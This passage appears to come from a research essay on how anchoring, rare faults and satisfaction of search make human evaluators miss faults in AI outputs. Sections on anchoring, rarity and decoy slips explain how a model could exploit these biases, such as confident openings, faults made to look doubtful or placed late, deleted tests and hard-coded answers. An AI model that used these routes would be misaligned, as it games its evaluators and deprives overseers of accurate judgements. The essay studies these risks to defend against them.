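A checklist can remind doctors either to think carefully or to consider particular diseases. "SLOW", a checklist of the first kind, failed. Lists of diseases look more promising. In a direct comparison, a checklist of general questions about biased thinking brought no significant benefit, but a list of 25 possible diagnoses for the case improved accuracy.

*Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially* explains why such lists might work. The diagnoses doctors have in mind determine what information they look for and how they interpret it, so they can miss a disease they haven't thought of even as evidence for it comes in. In the tuberculosis case, a list of causes of breathlessness and weight loss might have prompted someone to ask about drugs that suppress the immune system.

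The medical evidence therefore supports giving evaluators a list of faults to check for rather than advice such as "question your first impression". A list for code written by an AI agent might include deleted or weakened tests, programs that return fixed answers for the test inputs, and hidden error messages. Such a list is also an easy way to give evaluators some of the knowledge that protected the Brazilian residents. However, it covers only faults that somebody has thought of. Nobody would have listed Bowkis and colleagues' example of an agent that named a file "scheming_test.py". Evaluators may also treat a completed list as proof that an output is sound, which would be another form of premature closure.

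### An output's opening and the evaluator's verdict

The medical findings predict that an output's opening summary will influence how an evaluator judges the rest. Suppose a coding agent begins its report by saying it fixed a bug in how a program converts dates. The evaluator will probably check the date conversion, but may be less likely to notice that the agent also switched off a failing test.

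Ly and colleagues' table suggests that anchoring may not reduce the total amount of checking. When the triage note mentioned heart failure, doctors did more tests for heart failure and fewer for a clot. An evaluator who believes a misleading summary might work just as hard but check the wrong things, so a developer can't rule out anchoring by measuring how long evaluators spend or how many tests they run.

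If the prediction holds, a model could exploit evaluators' tendency to anchor on an output's opening. Doctors' average behaviour moved in a predictable direction, which suggests that many evaluators would make the same error. The error would also vary with the opening, which the model writes. Writing a better opening may be much easier to learn than doing better work. Suppose the opening accounts for 30% of an evaluator's score and the rest of the output for 70%. A model that makes its opening seem two points better gains 0.6 points overall, and it would have to improve the rest by almost 0.9 points to gain as much.

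Availability bias is harder to exploit because it depends on what the evaluator has seen recently. A model usually can't control that, and developers can randomise it.

First impressions can be accurate. In *Clarifying the muddle*, Amoretti and Lalumera (2026) argue that some so-called biases are reliable shortcuts in the right environment. For example, a doctor who sees a typical case of appendicitis is usually right to act quickly. Similarly, a clear and accurate summary may be a good sign that the rest of an AI system's work is competent. But this shortcut works only as long as good openings predict good work, and training on evaluators' scores can weaken that connection by rewarding good openings regardless of what follows. Trusting a clear summary might therefore be sensible at the start of training but cause evaluators to miss errors by the end.

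The experiments on evaluators described so far don't isolate this effect. Hosking and colleagues' irrelevant responses were irrelevant throughout, and in Wen and colleagues' experiment training changed the whole argument or program. A direct test would use two versions of each output with a known fault, identical except that one opens by confidently reporting success and the other opens by only stating the task. Each evaluator would see one version at random. The test would also need sound outputs with the same two openings, to show whether the confident opening made evaluators worse at telling faulty outputs from sound ones or only raised their threshold for calling any output faulty.

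Ly and colleagues suggest giving doctors a patient's symptoms instead of a diagnosis. Similarly, evaluators could see a model's work and give a provisional verdict before reading the model's summary of it. This should be easy for a short program or a single answer, but it may be impractical for an agent's log of several thousand steps, since the evaluator needs some guide to where to look. A developer could still test whether the summary helps or misleads evaluators by withholding it for a small random sample and comparing how many known faults they catch with and without it.

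## Missing faults because they are rare

Even evaluators who know what to look for may miss a fault if they seldom encounter one. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the *prevalence effect*. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) describes an influential experiment from 2005. People missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of images did. Later studies found the effect in searches for weapons in luggage, hazards on the road and tumours in breast X-rays.

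When targets are rare, people stop searching sooner and want more evidence before they report one. These changes seem to be why they miss more of them.

### Wanting more evidence

Someone who wants to be right as often as possible should be slower to report rare faults. Suppose a reviewer reads programs and forms an impression of how suspicious each one looks, which we can write as a number x. For sound programs x follows a standard bell curve around 0, and for faulty ones it follows the same curve around 2, so the reviewer's discrimination is d′ = 2. A given x is then e^(2x − 2) times as likely to come from a faulty program as from a sound one. A fault is more likely than not if

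e^(2x − 2) > (1 − prevalence) / prevalence

which is the same as

x > 1 + ½ ln((1 − prevalence) / prevalence)

The right-hand side is the threshold that gives the most correct verdicts, and it rises as faults become rarer.

| Prevalence | Best threshold | Faults missed | False alarms | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 16% | 16% | 84% |
| 20% | 1.69 | 38% | 4.5% | 89% |
| 5% | 2.47 | 68% | 0.7% | 96% |

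The reviewer is equally skilled in every row. At 5% prevalence, 1,000 programs contain 50 faults. The reviewer catches 16 of them and raises 6 false alarms. If the threshold stayed at 1, the reviewer would catch 42 faults but raise about 150 false alarms.

The developer may not want to maximise accuracy, however. If a miss is worse than a false alarm, the right side of the first inequality should be divided by how many times worse it is. At 5% prevalence, a developer for whom a miss is 19 times as bad should want a threshold of 1, which is the threshold that maximises accuracy at 50% prevalence.

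Real people also shift their thresholds in this direction, though they don't do the algebra. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a prevalence of around 50% and one of 30% or less, usually 2% to 5%. On average, low prevalence made people's thresholds stricter by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, and had no reliable effect on discrimination. There is little doubt about the direction of the shift, but its true size may be smaller, because small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, which can happen when disappointing results go unpublished. Also, fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

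### Stopping sooner

A person who has found nothing tends to stop searching sooner when targets are rare. Evaluators who become more willing to report faults will still miss any fault on a page they never read.

In Peltier and Becker (2017), *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, 141 students looked for a letter T among similar shapes, and one display in ten contained a T. Students who spent longer on the displays without a T tended to be more accurate (correlation 0.79). That doesn't show that making people search longer would help, and Kunar and colleagues note that slowing people down in experiments did little to reduce the effect.

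People also stop sooner if the targets they find turn up quickly. *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times* describes experiments in which researchers tracked people's eyes and inserted the target partway through the search without the searchers noticing. When the target was inserted after two seconds, people gave up on displays with no target about 25% sooner than people who saw ordinary displays. If the same is true of reading AI outputs, a developer who trains evaluators on obvious faults may teach them to stop reading too early.

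### The same cancers in the clinic and in a test

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether experts miss more in their real job. They took breast X-rays from 50 women with cancer and 50 without, and added them under fictitious names to an American hospital's screening work over nine months. Fourteen radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising a planted case during normal work. The planted cases raised the prevalence of cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases, half of them cancers, in a session of about three hours.

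The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the session. False alarms rose from 20% to 27%, although this difference could be due to chance. In the session, all six radiologists found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one radiologist found each of the other eight. The cancers were therefore visible to experts who expected to find them.

The two settings differed in more than prevalence. In the session, the radiologists knew they were in a study and their decisions would affect no patient, so they may have concentrated harder or felt freer to report doubtful spots. Evans and colleagues think motivation would, if anything, have been higher in the clinic. Only one radiologist read each case in the clinic, and eight of the fourteen who read there did not take part in the later session. The results were similar for the six who did both,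 but were based on fewer readings.

A change of threshold also doesn't seem to explain the whole difference. The error rates imply a d′ of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the session, so the radiologists may have been better at telling cancers from healthy tissue in the session. They might have searched for longer, or the quieter setting might have helped. These d′ values are rough because they are based on 50 cases of each kind.

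Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, suggests that low prevalence may account for about half of the cancers missed in screening. That estimate attributes the entire gap between the 30% and 12% miss rates to prevalence, which this study can't establish. The gap is still strong evidence that error rates measured on a test full of faults can be far too low for ordinary work.

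### How people learn that targets are rare

People can adjust to low prevalence only if they have some idea of it. In laboratory studies, they often learn it from being told after each item whether they were right. If they are repeatedly told that "nothing there" was correct, they learn to expect nothing. Caruso and colleagues found that this kind of feedback made the shift in threshold considerably larger.

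In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) tested this with 25 novices and 21 medical professionals, most of them laboratory technologists. Participants judged whether pictures of white blood cells showed blasts, abnormal cells that can indicate leukaemia. The share of blasts started at 50% and dropped to 20% without warning. With feedback, both groups became stricter about calling a cell a blast after the drop, though the professionals changed less. Without feedback, neither group's threshold changed significantly. But the professionals who started without feedback were already strict at 50%, perhaps because they brought expectations from work.

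Without feedback, rarity can have the opposite effect. Levari and colleagues showed people dots ranging from blue to purple and asked which were blue. As blue dots became rarer, people started to call more of the purplish ones blue. Likewise, when unethical research proposals became rarer, people judged more of the ambiguous proposals to be unethical. According to Lyu and colleagues, this reversal is robust when the category has no clear boundary and people don't know how common it is, but less consistent in searches for a well-defined target. The effect may also depend on expertise. In *Hip fracture or not?*, experts were less willing to report a fracture when fractures were rare, while novices were more willing, though the statistical evidence for this difference was weak.

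The effect of rarity on an AI evaluator may depend on what they are judging. An evaluator who checks whether code deletes the wrong files, and knows that this almost never happens, is likely to miss more of the cases that do occur. One who judges whether answers are condescending, and gets no feedback, might start objecting to milder remarks as the worst ones disappear. The developer would then see a steady complaint rate even though the model had improved.

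### When a majority vote makes misses worse

The closest evidence on AI training comes from people who label medical images. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) examined whether the prevalence effect persists when several people label each image, and whether it carries over to a model trained on the labels.

The analysis began with older data on 96 students who had sorted pictures of blood cells into blasts and normal cells. The students practised with feedback and then worked without it, but the researchers told them the share of blasts before each block. When that share was 10%, individual students missed 51.1% of the blasts on average.

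Epping and colleagues then drew random sets of one, three, five or seven judgements for each picture and took the majority verdict. Larger sets produced fewer errors in almost all conditions, but they led to more missed blasts at 10% prevalence and more false alarms at 90%.

A simple case shows why. Suppose each of three people has the same chance c of catching a blast, independently of the others. The majority catches it if all three do, which has probability c³, or if exactly two do, which has probability 3c²(1 − c). The majority's chance is therefore

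c³ + 3c²(1 − c)

Subtracting c gives the gain from voting, c(1 − c)(2c − 1), which is positive if c is above one half and negative if it is below. If each person catches 70% of blasts, three voters catch 78%. At the students' rate of 48.9%, three voters catch 48.4%, and at 30% they catch 22%.

Majority voting helps with the blasts that most people recognise and hurts with those that most people miss. Real pictures differ in difficulty, so an average can hide both effects. Voting would do the same to faults in AI outputs. If 30% of evaluators notice a certain kind of security hole, a large enough panel voting by majority will almost always miss it, because most evaluators share the same error. Rarity makes all evaluators less willing to report a fault, so a fault that a majority would otherwise catch can become one that a majority misses.

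### A field experiment with paid labelling contests

Epping and colleagues next ran an experiment on DiagnosUs, an app on which people compete for small cash prizes by labelling medical images. The 290 participants again looked for blasts. A third of the images had known answers; participants got feedback on these, and their answers determined their place in the contest. The other two thirds represented the real labelling work. Participants got no feedback on these images, and 20% of them showed blasts.

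Blasts made up either 20% of the known-answer items, as in the real work, or 50% ("balanced"). Participants either answered yes or no, or used a slider to give the probability that the cell was a blast. Each participant saw only one of the four combinations.

Balanced known-answer items reduced misses on the real work and increased false alarms, whichever way people answered. With the 20% items, participants missed about 35% to 40% of the blasts and raised false alarms on 10% to 15% of normal cells. Balanced items brought the two error rates much closer together, as we would expect if the feedback mainly moved people's thresholds. The real work was the same in both conditions, but blasts made up about 30% of all the pictures a participant saw in the balanced condition, compared with 20% in the other.

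Epping and colleagues then combined nine answers for each picture. When they used the share of people who said yes, the group missed 28% of the blasts on the 20% items. Averaging people's probability estimates led to far fewer misses, because someone who gives a 40% chance of a blast is expressing doubt that would be lost in a plain "no".

Probabilities can also be corrected. Participants who gave them did so on the known-answer items as well, which shows how often a stated 30%, for example, turned out to be a blast. The researchers fitted the following formula to those items:

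ln(f / (1 − f)) = α ln(p / (1 − p)) + β

Here p is the stated probability and f is the corrected one. The formula works on odds, so 30% counts as 3 to 7. A positive β raises every probability. For example, if α is 1 and β is 1.1, the odds triple and 30% becomes 56%. An α above 1 moves probabilities further from 50%, and an α between 0 and 1 moves them closer to it. The best α and β make the known answers most probable.

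The researchers applied the correction to each participant separately, averaged the results, and then corrected the averages with a second fit. The table gives approximate results with the 20% known-answer items, counting anything above 50% as a report of a blast.

| Whose answer | Blasts missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One person, uncorrected | 35–40% | 10–15% |
| One person, corrected | 60% | 3% |
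| Nine people, share saying yes | 28% | under 3% |
| Nine people, average of corrected answers | 55% | under 3% |
| Nine people, average corrected again | 9% | 3% |

Correcting individuals' judgements made the misses worse. Epping and colleagues suggest that each person had seen too few known-answer items to fit the correction reliably, and that the correction can overshoot at low prevalence. There may also be a simpler reason. When only one cell in five is a blast, a well-calibrated person with modest skill will usually put the probability that a doubtful picture shows a blast below 50%, and so will report few blasts. The accuracy-maximising reviewer in the first table behaves the same way.

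The averages were too low for a different reason. If nine people each have partly separate grounds for suspicion, their combined evidence is stronger than any one person's, but an average can't exceed the highest answer in it. In one example dataset, about 75% of the pictures whose average answer was between 29% and 43% were blasts. The second correction moved many of those averages above 50%, which is why misses fell so sharply.

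As long as α is positive, the second correction doesn't change how the pictures rank from least to most suspicious, so for a yes-or-no decision a developer could get the same result by reporting everything above a lower cut-off, such as 30%. The group's average already separated most blasts from normal cells, but the 50% cut-off wasted that information. The correction is also useful when the model needs accurate probabilities to learn from.

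Finally, the researchers trained image-recognition models on the different sets of labels and tested them on new pictures. The models largely reproduced the labellers' errors. Those trained on the yes-or-no labels missed 24% of the blasts, slightly fewer than the 28% missed in the labels. With the 20% known-answer items, models trained on the twice-corrected labels missed the fewest blasts. Every model's probabilities were less accurate than those in its training labels, so the model still needs checking even after the labels are corrected.

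This is good evidence that a labelling process can pass the prevalence effect on to a model, and that fairly cheap changes reduce it. But the study tested only one task, sorting single pictures into two kinds, at only two prevalence levels. Judging a long answer or an agent's log involves more searching. The researchers also got enough normal cells by rotating each normal example to make three more, which can't be done with answers or logs. Two of the paper's authors, including the lead author, list an affiliation with Centaur Labs, which created DiagnosUs. The company has an interest in showing that its labels can be made reliable, so a replication elsewhere would be useful.

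### Bursts of common targets

Another way to lower people's thresholds is to interrupt the work with short periods in which targets are common. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes an experiment in which people searched 1,000 simulated luggage X-rays without feedback. Only 2% of the bags contained a target. The researchers inserted ten blocks of 40 bags in which half contained a target, and gave feedback on those. Misses in the rare-target blocks fell to the level of the inserted blocks, but false alarms rose, and people's ability to tell bags with targets from bags without them stayed about the same. Two later studies, with professionals who screen cervical cells and with airport screeners, found that short periods of common targets improved this ability as well.

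It is unclear how long the effect of a burst lasts. Chen and Howe say that it fades within a few dozen items. Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, found a longer-lasting effect among 803 DiagnosUs users who judged pictures of skin for signs of cancer. After 80 pictures with feedback, people were more willing to report cancer in the next set if half of the 80 had shown cancer, and less willing if only 20% had. The effect did not fade during the next set and showed no clear sign of fading even when people returned a day or more later. The shifts were modest, and sets without feedback had no clear effect.

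If this holds for AI evaluators, a short practice session with many faults before a long audit could help, and a warm-up with realistic, mostly sound examples could do harm.

### Planting cases throughout the work

Chen and Howe wanted a more lasting effect, so they planted targets throughout the task. They compared this with the method used by a breast-screening service in Victoria, Australia, where two people examine every image and a third settles disagreements. In the planted version, only one person examined each image at first. This freed time for extra images that all contained a target and came with feedback, which raised the prevalence of targets from 4% to 44%. Participants knew about the planted images and their purpose.

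In the first experiment, people looked for a faint letter T. Planting led them to find more targets, and there was weak evidence that their discrimination improved. In the second experiment, the targets were blurred discs that looked more like tumours. People again found more targets, but false alarms nearly tripled, to about 20%, and discrimination was no better than with double screening. Chen and Howe concluded that the method did not merit a trial in a clinic.

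The experiments were small, with seven pairs of initial observers in each, nearly all of them students. They also compared planting faults with adding a second reader, not with leaving a single reader unaided. A developer that can't afford two evaluators per output might still benefit from planted faults, particularly if a quick test can dismiss false alarms. Running a suspicious program is often quick, whereas a false alarm in breast screening means further tests and worry for the patient.

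The planted faults would have to resemble the real ones. Chen and Howe cite an experiment in which a common tool in the luggage made people better at finding a rare tool, but a water bottle in 44% of the bags did not help them find guns that appeared in 1%. Planting false citations may therefore do little to help evaluators notice security holes.

### Motivation, pay and selection

Kunar and colleagues tried to change people's thresholds for reporting a tumour by giving them false feedback on their performance. Sixty participants without medical training searched breast X-rays, 4% of which contained a tumour. After each block, some read that most people miss 20% of cancers but that they themselves were missing about 40%. This group missed fewer tumours than a group without feedback but raised more false alarms, and its ability to tell X-rays with tumours from those without did not change.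 When the researchers gave participants falsely poor figures for both misses and false alarms, misses did not fall and false alarms still rose.

Honest appeals had mixed results. Signing a pledge to do one's best reduced misses in a search for letters but not in the X-ray task, where stressing the task's medical importance did reduce them. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that extra pay for finding rare targets can also help. By paying AI evaluators a bonus for each real fault they find, a developer would show that it cares more about misses than false alarms, but without a penalty for false alarms, the bonus might encourage evaluators to report everything.

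These methods mostly change how willing people are to report a target. Peltier and Becker looked instead for people who are better at finding rare ones. Five measures, including visual memory, sustained attention and performance when half the displays had a target, together explained more than half of the differences in accuracy between students. Performance with common targets predicted performance with rare ones well, with a correlation of 0.67. This is useful because testing someone on rare faults takes a very large number of items. The students were searching for the letter T, which takes hardly any subject knowledge, so it is unknown whether such a test would pick out good reviewers of code or legal advice, where that knowledge matters.

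Software that points out suspicious places is another possible remedy, and the section on AI tools discusses it.

### What to expect as models improve

The medical evidence predicts that as a model gets better, evaluators will miss a growing share of its remaining faults, even if those faults are no harder to see. In the first table, when prevalence fell from 20% to 5%, the miss rate rose from 38% to 68%. Out of 1,000 outputs, the reviewer would miss 34 faults instead of 76, so the work that passes review would still be better than before. But a developer who assumed the reviewer still missed 38% would expect only 19 missed faults.

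This adds to the effect described earlier, in which training removes obvious faults and leaves subtle ones. The two effects have different remedies, and a developer could tell them apart by planting the same known faults in the outputs of an old model and a new one. If evaluators miss more of the planted faults in the new model's outputs, a likely cause is that evaluators expect fewer faults there, since the planted faults are no subtler than before.

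Such measurements need a realistic setting. Epping and colleagues recommend keeping one set of known-answer items with the natural share of faults, to measure performance, and another with more faults and feedback, to train people. Evans and colleagues planted cases slowly, which is a model for the first set, and they suggest that hospitals could use this method for routine quality checks. The method is slow because, at a prevalence of 1%, an evaluator has to review about 5,000 outputs to encounter 50 faults.

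A model could learn during training to exploit part of this error. An evaluator who is reluctant to report faults still reports obvious ones but lets doubtful ones pass, which rewards the model for making its faults look doubtful. Reluctance that applied equally to all faults would not create this incentive. An evaluator who stops reading early will miss faults late in a long output, and training can affect both how long a model's outputs are and where their faults fall.

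The prediction is weaker when evaluators choose between two outputs. Suppose exactly one of two programs has a fault, and the reviewer with d′ = 2 picks whichever looks less suspicious. The reviewer will be right 92% of the time, however rare faults are in general, because this choice involves no threshold. But evaluators may instead start by asking whether either program has a fault worth reporting. If they use the strict threshold for 5% prevalence, they will usually find none in either, and if they then choose at random, they will be right only about 66% of the time. In practice they would probably choose by style or length. They may also read both programs less carefully because they expect both to work, and asking for a comparison doesn't prevent this.

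## Missing a second fault after finding the first

Finding one fault can make a reviewer more likely to miss another. Radiologists call this *satisfaction of search*, a name from the 1960s, when researchers assumed that radiologists felt satisfied after their first find and stopped looking. *Why we still miss breast cancers* (Chotai, Gadwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a 48-year-old woman with a lump in her right breast. Her mammogram showed a mass there, and a biopsy confirmed cancer. A later CT scan revealed another cancer in her left breast. The radiologist had overlooked a faint sign of it on the original mammogram.

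The radiologist might have missed that sign even if the right breast had been healthy, so a case like this can't show that finding the first abnormality caused the miss.

### Isolating the effect

In *Satisfaction of Search in Diagnostic Radiology*, Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1990) measured how well readers detected an abnormality on an X-ray with and without a simulated nodule (a small round spot) added elsewhere on the image. They ignored responses to the nodule. The original abnormality was identical in both versions, but readers detected it less accurately when the nodule was present.

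The size of the effect depends on how researchers calculate it. Many studies count only cases where people found the obvious target first. This excludes cases where the faint target was easy enough to find first, so the remaining cases are harder than average and the effect looks too large. *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”*, a review of the field by Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021), compares four calculations on one set of data. The effect appeared in all four, ranging from 0.93 to 1.63 standard deviations.

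### Why it might happen

Early stopping is the original explanation. A reader who has found something ends the search sooner and never gets to the rest.

According to the *perceptual set* theory, the reader keeps searching but is now more likely to notice things that resemble the first find. In a simulated baggage search with nearly 100 kinds of target, people missed fewer second targets when the two were identical, such as two pistols. They still missed some, so perceptual set can't be the whole explanation.

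The *resource depletion* theory holds that the first find takes up memory or attention that the reader needs for the rest of the search. In one experiment, people missed fewer second targets if the first one vanished from the screen after they found it. Adamo and colleagues suggest that the theories can be combined if the first find stays in memory as a picture of what to look for, which would use up capacity and also bias the search towards similar targets.

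### The evidence against early stopping

For years the evidence seemed to rule out the idea that readers miss a second abnormality because they stop searching after finding the first. Berbaum, Franken and colleagues reported in *Time Course of Satisfaction of Search* (1991) that ten readers spent the same total time on chest X-rays whether the images showed no lesions, one or two. They typically inspected an X-ray for 46 seconds, finding the added nodule after 18 seconds and the original abnormality after 25.

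*Role of faulty visual search in the satisfaction of search effect* (Berbaum, Franken and colleagues, 1998) tracked the eyes of 20 radiologists. When the radiologists missed an abnormality, they had looked at it for an average of 7.8 seconds if there was also a nodule and 7.5 seconds if there wasn't. They had looked in the right place but failed to recognise or report what was there.

Later studies point to a stricter threshold for reporting. In *Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015* (Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues, 2015), adding a nodule had no effect on discrimination or inspection time, but it made 20 radiologists more reluctant to report anything else. *The Impact of Fatigue on Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography* (Krupinski, Berbaum and colleagues, 2017) found the same in radiologists near the end of a working day. With the nodule present, the rate of correct reports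 fell from about 0.39 to 0.33 and the rate of false alarms from 0.10 to 0.05. Reanalysis of the older film studies showed both a stricter threshold and worse discrimination, and nobody has explained why the newer studies show only the stricter threshold.

### The 2026 experiment

Total inspection time can hide early stopping because it includes the time a reader spends examining and reporting the first abnormality. In a 2013 study of chest CT scans, readers spent 9 seconds longer on the slices that contained an added nodule and 12 seconds less on all the others, so their total time hardly changed.

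Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Satisfaction of search*, designed a task that separates the two. Sixty people without medical training had 30 minutes to search 60 photographs of forests and jungles for semi-transparent faces. Each photograph contained zero, one or two faces. The key photographs came in three versions: with an obvious face and a faint one, with only the obvious face, and with only the faint one. Each participant saw one version of each key photograph. Eighteen radiologists did a shorter form of the task at a conference.

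| | Lay people | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Found the faint face when it was alone | 58.3% | 68.5% |
| Found the faint face when an obvious one was also present | 48.1% | 50.0% |
| Time before giving up, faint face alone and missed | 16.5 s | 31.9 s |
| Time before giving up, obvious face found and faint one missed | 12.8 s | 21.2 s |

The lay people's times exclude the seconds they spent reporting a face. A programming error prevented this correction for the radiologists, so their search time probably fell by even more than the table shows. The drop in detection, relative to how much it varied from person to person, was 0.49 standard deviations for lay people and 0.68 for radiologists.

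The researchers also checked for the bias described above. If a share p of faint faces are found when alone, and the obvious face comes first in a share q of the cases where people find both, then the expected share of faint faces found after an obvious one is

pq / (pq + 1 − p)

even if the first find does no harm. For the lay participants p was 0.58 and q about 0.88, which gives roughly 55%. They actually found 46%, so most of the drop was real.

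People who searched for longer after finding an obvious face tended to show a smaller effect (correlation −0.32). This fits early stopping, but the correlation accounts for only about a tenth of the variation between people, and the experiment didn't test whether making participants search for longer would help them find more. It also included fewer than half the radiologists the researchers thought they needed, and they searched images of forests rather than X-rays. The experiment is good evidence that early stopping can contribute to the effect, but it doesn't overturn the eye-tracking results from real X-rays, where radiologists looked at what they missed.

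Stopping early may also have been a sensible use of limited time. Each lay participant saw 36 photographs with an obvious face and 24 without one. Twelve photographs in each group had a faint face, so the chance that one remained was one in three after an obvious find and one in two otherwise. Participants got no feedback during the main task, so they could have learned these odds only roughly. But a related experiment in *Probing Satisfaction of Search Using a Laboratory Analog of Medical Image Analysis* found a larger effect when photographs with two faces were rare.

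In AI outputs, finding one fault may instead make a second more likely. A model that gets one fact wrong about an obscure law is probably unreliable on that law and has made other mistakes about it. If faults cluster like this, an evaluator who finds one should spend longer looking for others.

### Experienced and novice searchers

*Assessing satisfaction of search in virtual mammograms for experienced and novice searchers* (Adamo, Roque and colleagues, 2023) compared 34 people with experience of breast imaging, mostly radiologists and trainees, with 42 students who had none. Both groups searched simulated mammograms for masses and calcifications (small deposits of calcium). On average, they found 52.2% of lesions that were alone in an image, but only 29.6% of matching lesions when they had already found another in the same image. The drop was practically the same in both groups.

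Students found 36.7% of second lesions when they were the same kind as the first and 18.9% when they were the other kind, as the perceptual set theory predicts. Experienced searchers found about 29% to 30% of both kinds, perhaps because they had learned that masses and calcifications occur together and so switched between them more easily.

However, the experienced searchers were no better than students at finding lesions overall, and both groups had false alarm rates above 50%. The simulated masses were all identical, as were the calcifications. The task may have given radiologists little chance to use their expertise, so the study is weak evidence about how much experience protects them in the clinic.

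### What each explanation predicts for evaluators

Suppose an AI system writes a long guide to moving a company's records to a new database. The second paragraph gives an obviously wrong release year for the software. Step 14 deletes the old records before anyone has checked that the new copy is complete. An evaluator notices the wrong year. Under each explanation, the evaluator could then miss step 14 for a different reason, and a different change would help.

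| Explanation | What the evaluator does next | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Skims the remaining steps or skips them | Requiring a verdict on every step |
| Perceptual set | Reads on, mainly checking dates and names | A reminder to look for other kinds of fault |
| Resource depletion | Reads on with the wrong year still in mind | Correcting the year before reading on |
| Stricter threshold | Finds step 14 odd but doesn't report it | Asking how likely each step is to be wrong |

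A developer could test these predictions with three versions of the guide, one with both faults and two with one fault each. To see whether evaluators stop early, the developer could measure how long they keep reading after finding the wrong year, excluding the time they spend reporting it. Nobody seems to have run such a test on people who review AI outputs, so it is still a prediction that the findings apply to them.

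The closest evidence on text comes from proofreading. *Eye Movements Reveal Satisfaction of Search Effects in Proofreading* (2019) found that people who spotted an obvious typo such as "carpeb" were less likely to spot a subtle one such as "mitsake". They also finished sooner and looked at the subtle typo for less time. *Satisfaction-of-Search (SOS) impacts multiple-target searches during proofreading* (Barach, Gloskey and Sheridan, 2021) reports the same pattern for lists of words. These results support early stopping, or at least a less thorough search, as the explanation, and show that the effect isn't confined to pictures. But a proofreader only has to recognise a misspelled word, whereas an evaluator has to think about what step 14 would do to see that it is wrong.

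Studies of code review offer at most weak evidence that reviewers miss a second fault after finding the first. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) found that files near the top of a proposed change attract more comments from reviewers, yet over 57% of these files later needed a bug fix. Reviewers may have commented on one problem and missed another. They may also have commented because the files were difficult, and difficult files contain more bugs whoever reviews them.

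### Could training exploit it?

Missing a second fault meets most of the conditions for an exploitable error. Many people do it, whether they do it depends on what else is in the output, and a model could easily include an obvious slip that distracts from a serious fault. However, the slip would also lower the output's score.

Suppose evaluators deduct 5 points for a serious error they catch and 1 point for a slip they catch. At the lay participants' detection rates, adding a slip reduces the expected penalty for the serious error by 0.102 × 5, or about 0.5 points. But the slip adds an expected penalty of about 0.95 points, because people notice it 95% of the time. Adding it would lower the total expected penalty only if the deduction for the serious error were more than nine times the deduction for the slip. If detection dropped as much as it did in the virtual mammograms, the deduction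 would still have to be more than four times as large. Training on scores therefore seems unlikely to teach a model to add slips as decoys, though it could where evaluators deduct almost nothing for them.

The incentive is stronger if evaluators send faulty work back for correction. The evaluator points out the wrong year, the model fixes it, and the evaluator approves the new version after checking only the year. If training rewards the final approval, the original error barely reduces the model's reward. In an audit where any fault means rejection, missing a second fault doesn't change the verdict, but it leaves the developer with an incomplete list of what to repair.

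### A fixed order of inspection

Searching in a fixed order is the oldest proposed remedy, and Chotai and colleagues still recommend surveying the whole image before concentrating on the first find. Trials with experienced readers have been disappointing. In *Can a Checklist Reduce SOS Errors in Chest Radiography?* (Berbaum, Franken and colleagues, 2006), 20 readers using a checklist showed no satisfaction-of-search effect, but they were less accurate overall than readers in an earlier study who described their search aloud (0.68 against 0.75, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The readers had to look away from the image to use the checklist, so Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues tried a spoken one in *The Influence of a Vocalized Checklist on Detection of Multiple Abnormalities* (2016). Even with it, radiologists were more reluctant to report other abnormalities when a nodule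 was present.

Beginners may benefit more from checklists. Kok, Abed and Robben (2017), in *Does the Use of a Checklist Help Medical Students*, gave 20 medical students a checklist for chest X-rays and compared them with 20 who had none. On images with several abnormalities, the checklist group found 50.1% of the abnormalities and the other group found 41.9%. The study didn't include the same abnormalities on their own, so the checklist may have helped students search in general without reducing the effect that finding one abnormality has on finding the next.

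Reviewers will follow a fixed order. In a preliminary test described in *Towards debiasing code review support* (2024), a tool led reviewers through a code change piece by piece, and they reached the end without skipping anything. That should counter early stopping, but it doesn't show that they caught more bugs. With a fixed order, reviewers may also miss more defects in whatever comes last. In *First Come First Served* (2022), an experiment with two planted defects, reviewers found one of them less often when its file came last. Developers could give different evaluators different orders.

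### A second pass

Chotai and colleagues also advise a deliberate second search after the first find, but they cite no trial of it. Laboratory evidence suggests that a person who searches again will often miss the same thing. In *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, 22 people searched each display twice. They missed a target both times in 17.8% of displays that contained an obvious target and a faint one, compared with 4.8%, about the rate expected by chance, when both targets were obvious.

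A second pass might work better if the first fault is removed beforehand, since removing a found target reduced later misses in the laboratory. This is easy to do with text or code. The evaluator or a tool corrects the wrong year, and the evaluator then rereads the corrected version from the beginning. But this won't help if the main problem is that the evaluator doesn't understand what step 14 would do.

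### Separate judgements for each claim

Evaluators could also judge each claim or step separately instead of giving one verdict on the whole output. They would then have to reach step 14 and judge it. Asking for a probability at each step should also reveal doubts that a stricter threshold would suppress. Judging steps separately might do less about perceptual set or depletion, because an evaluator who has just marked a wrong year is still affected by finding it when judging the next step. Assigning the steps to different people would prevent this but cost more.

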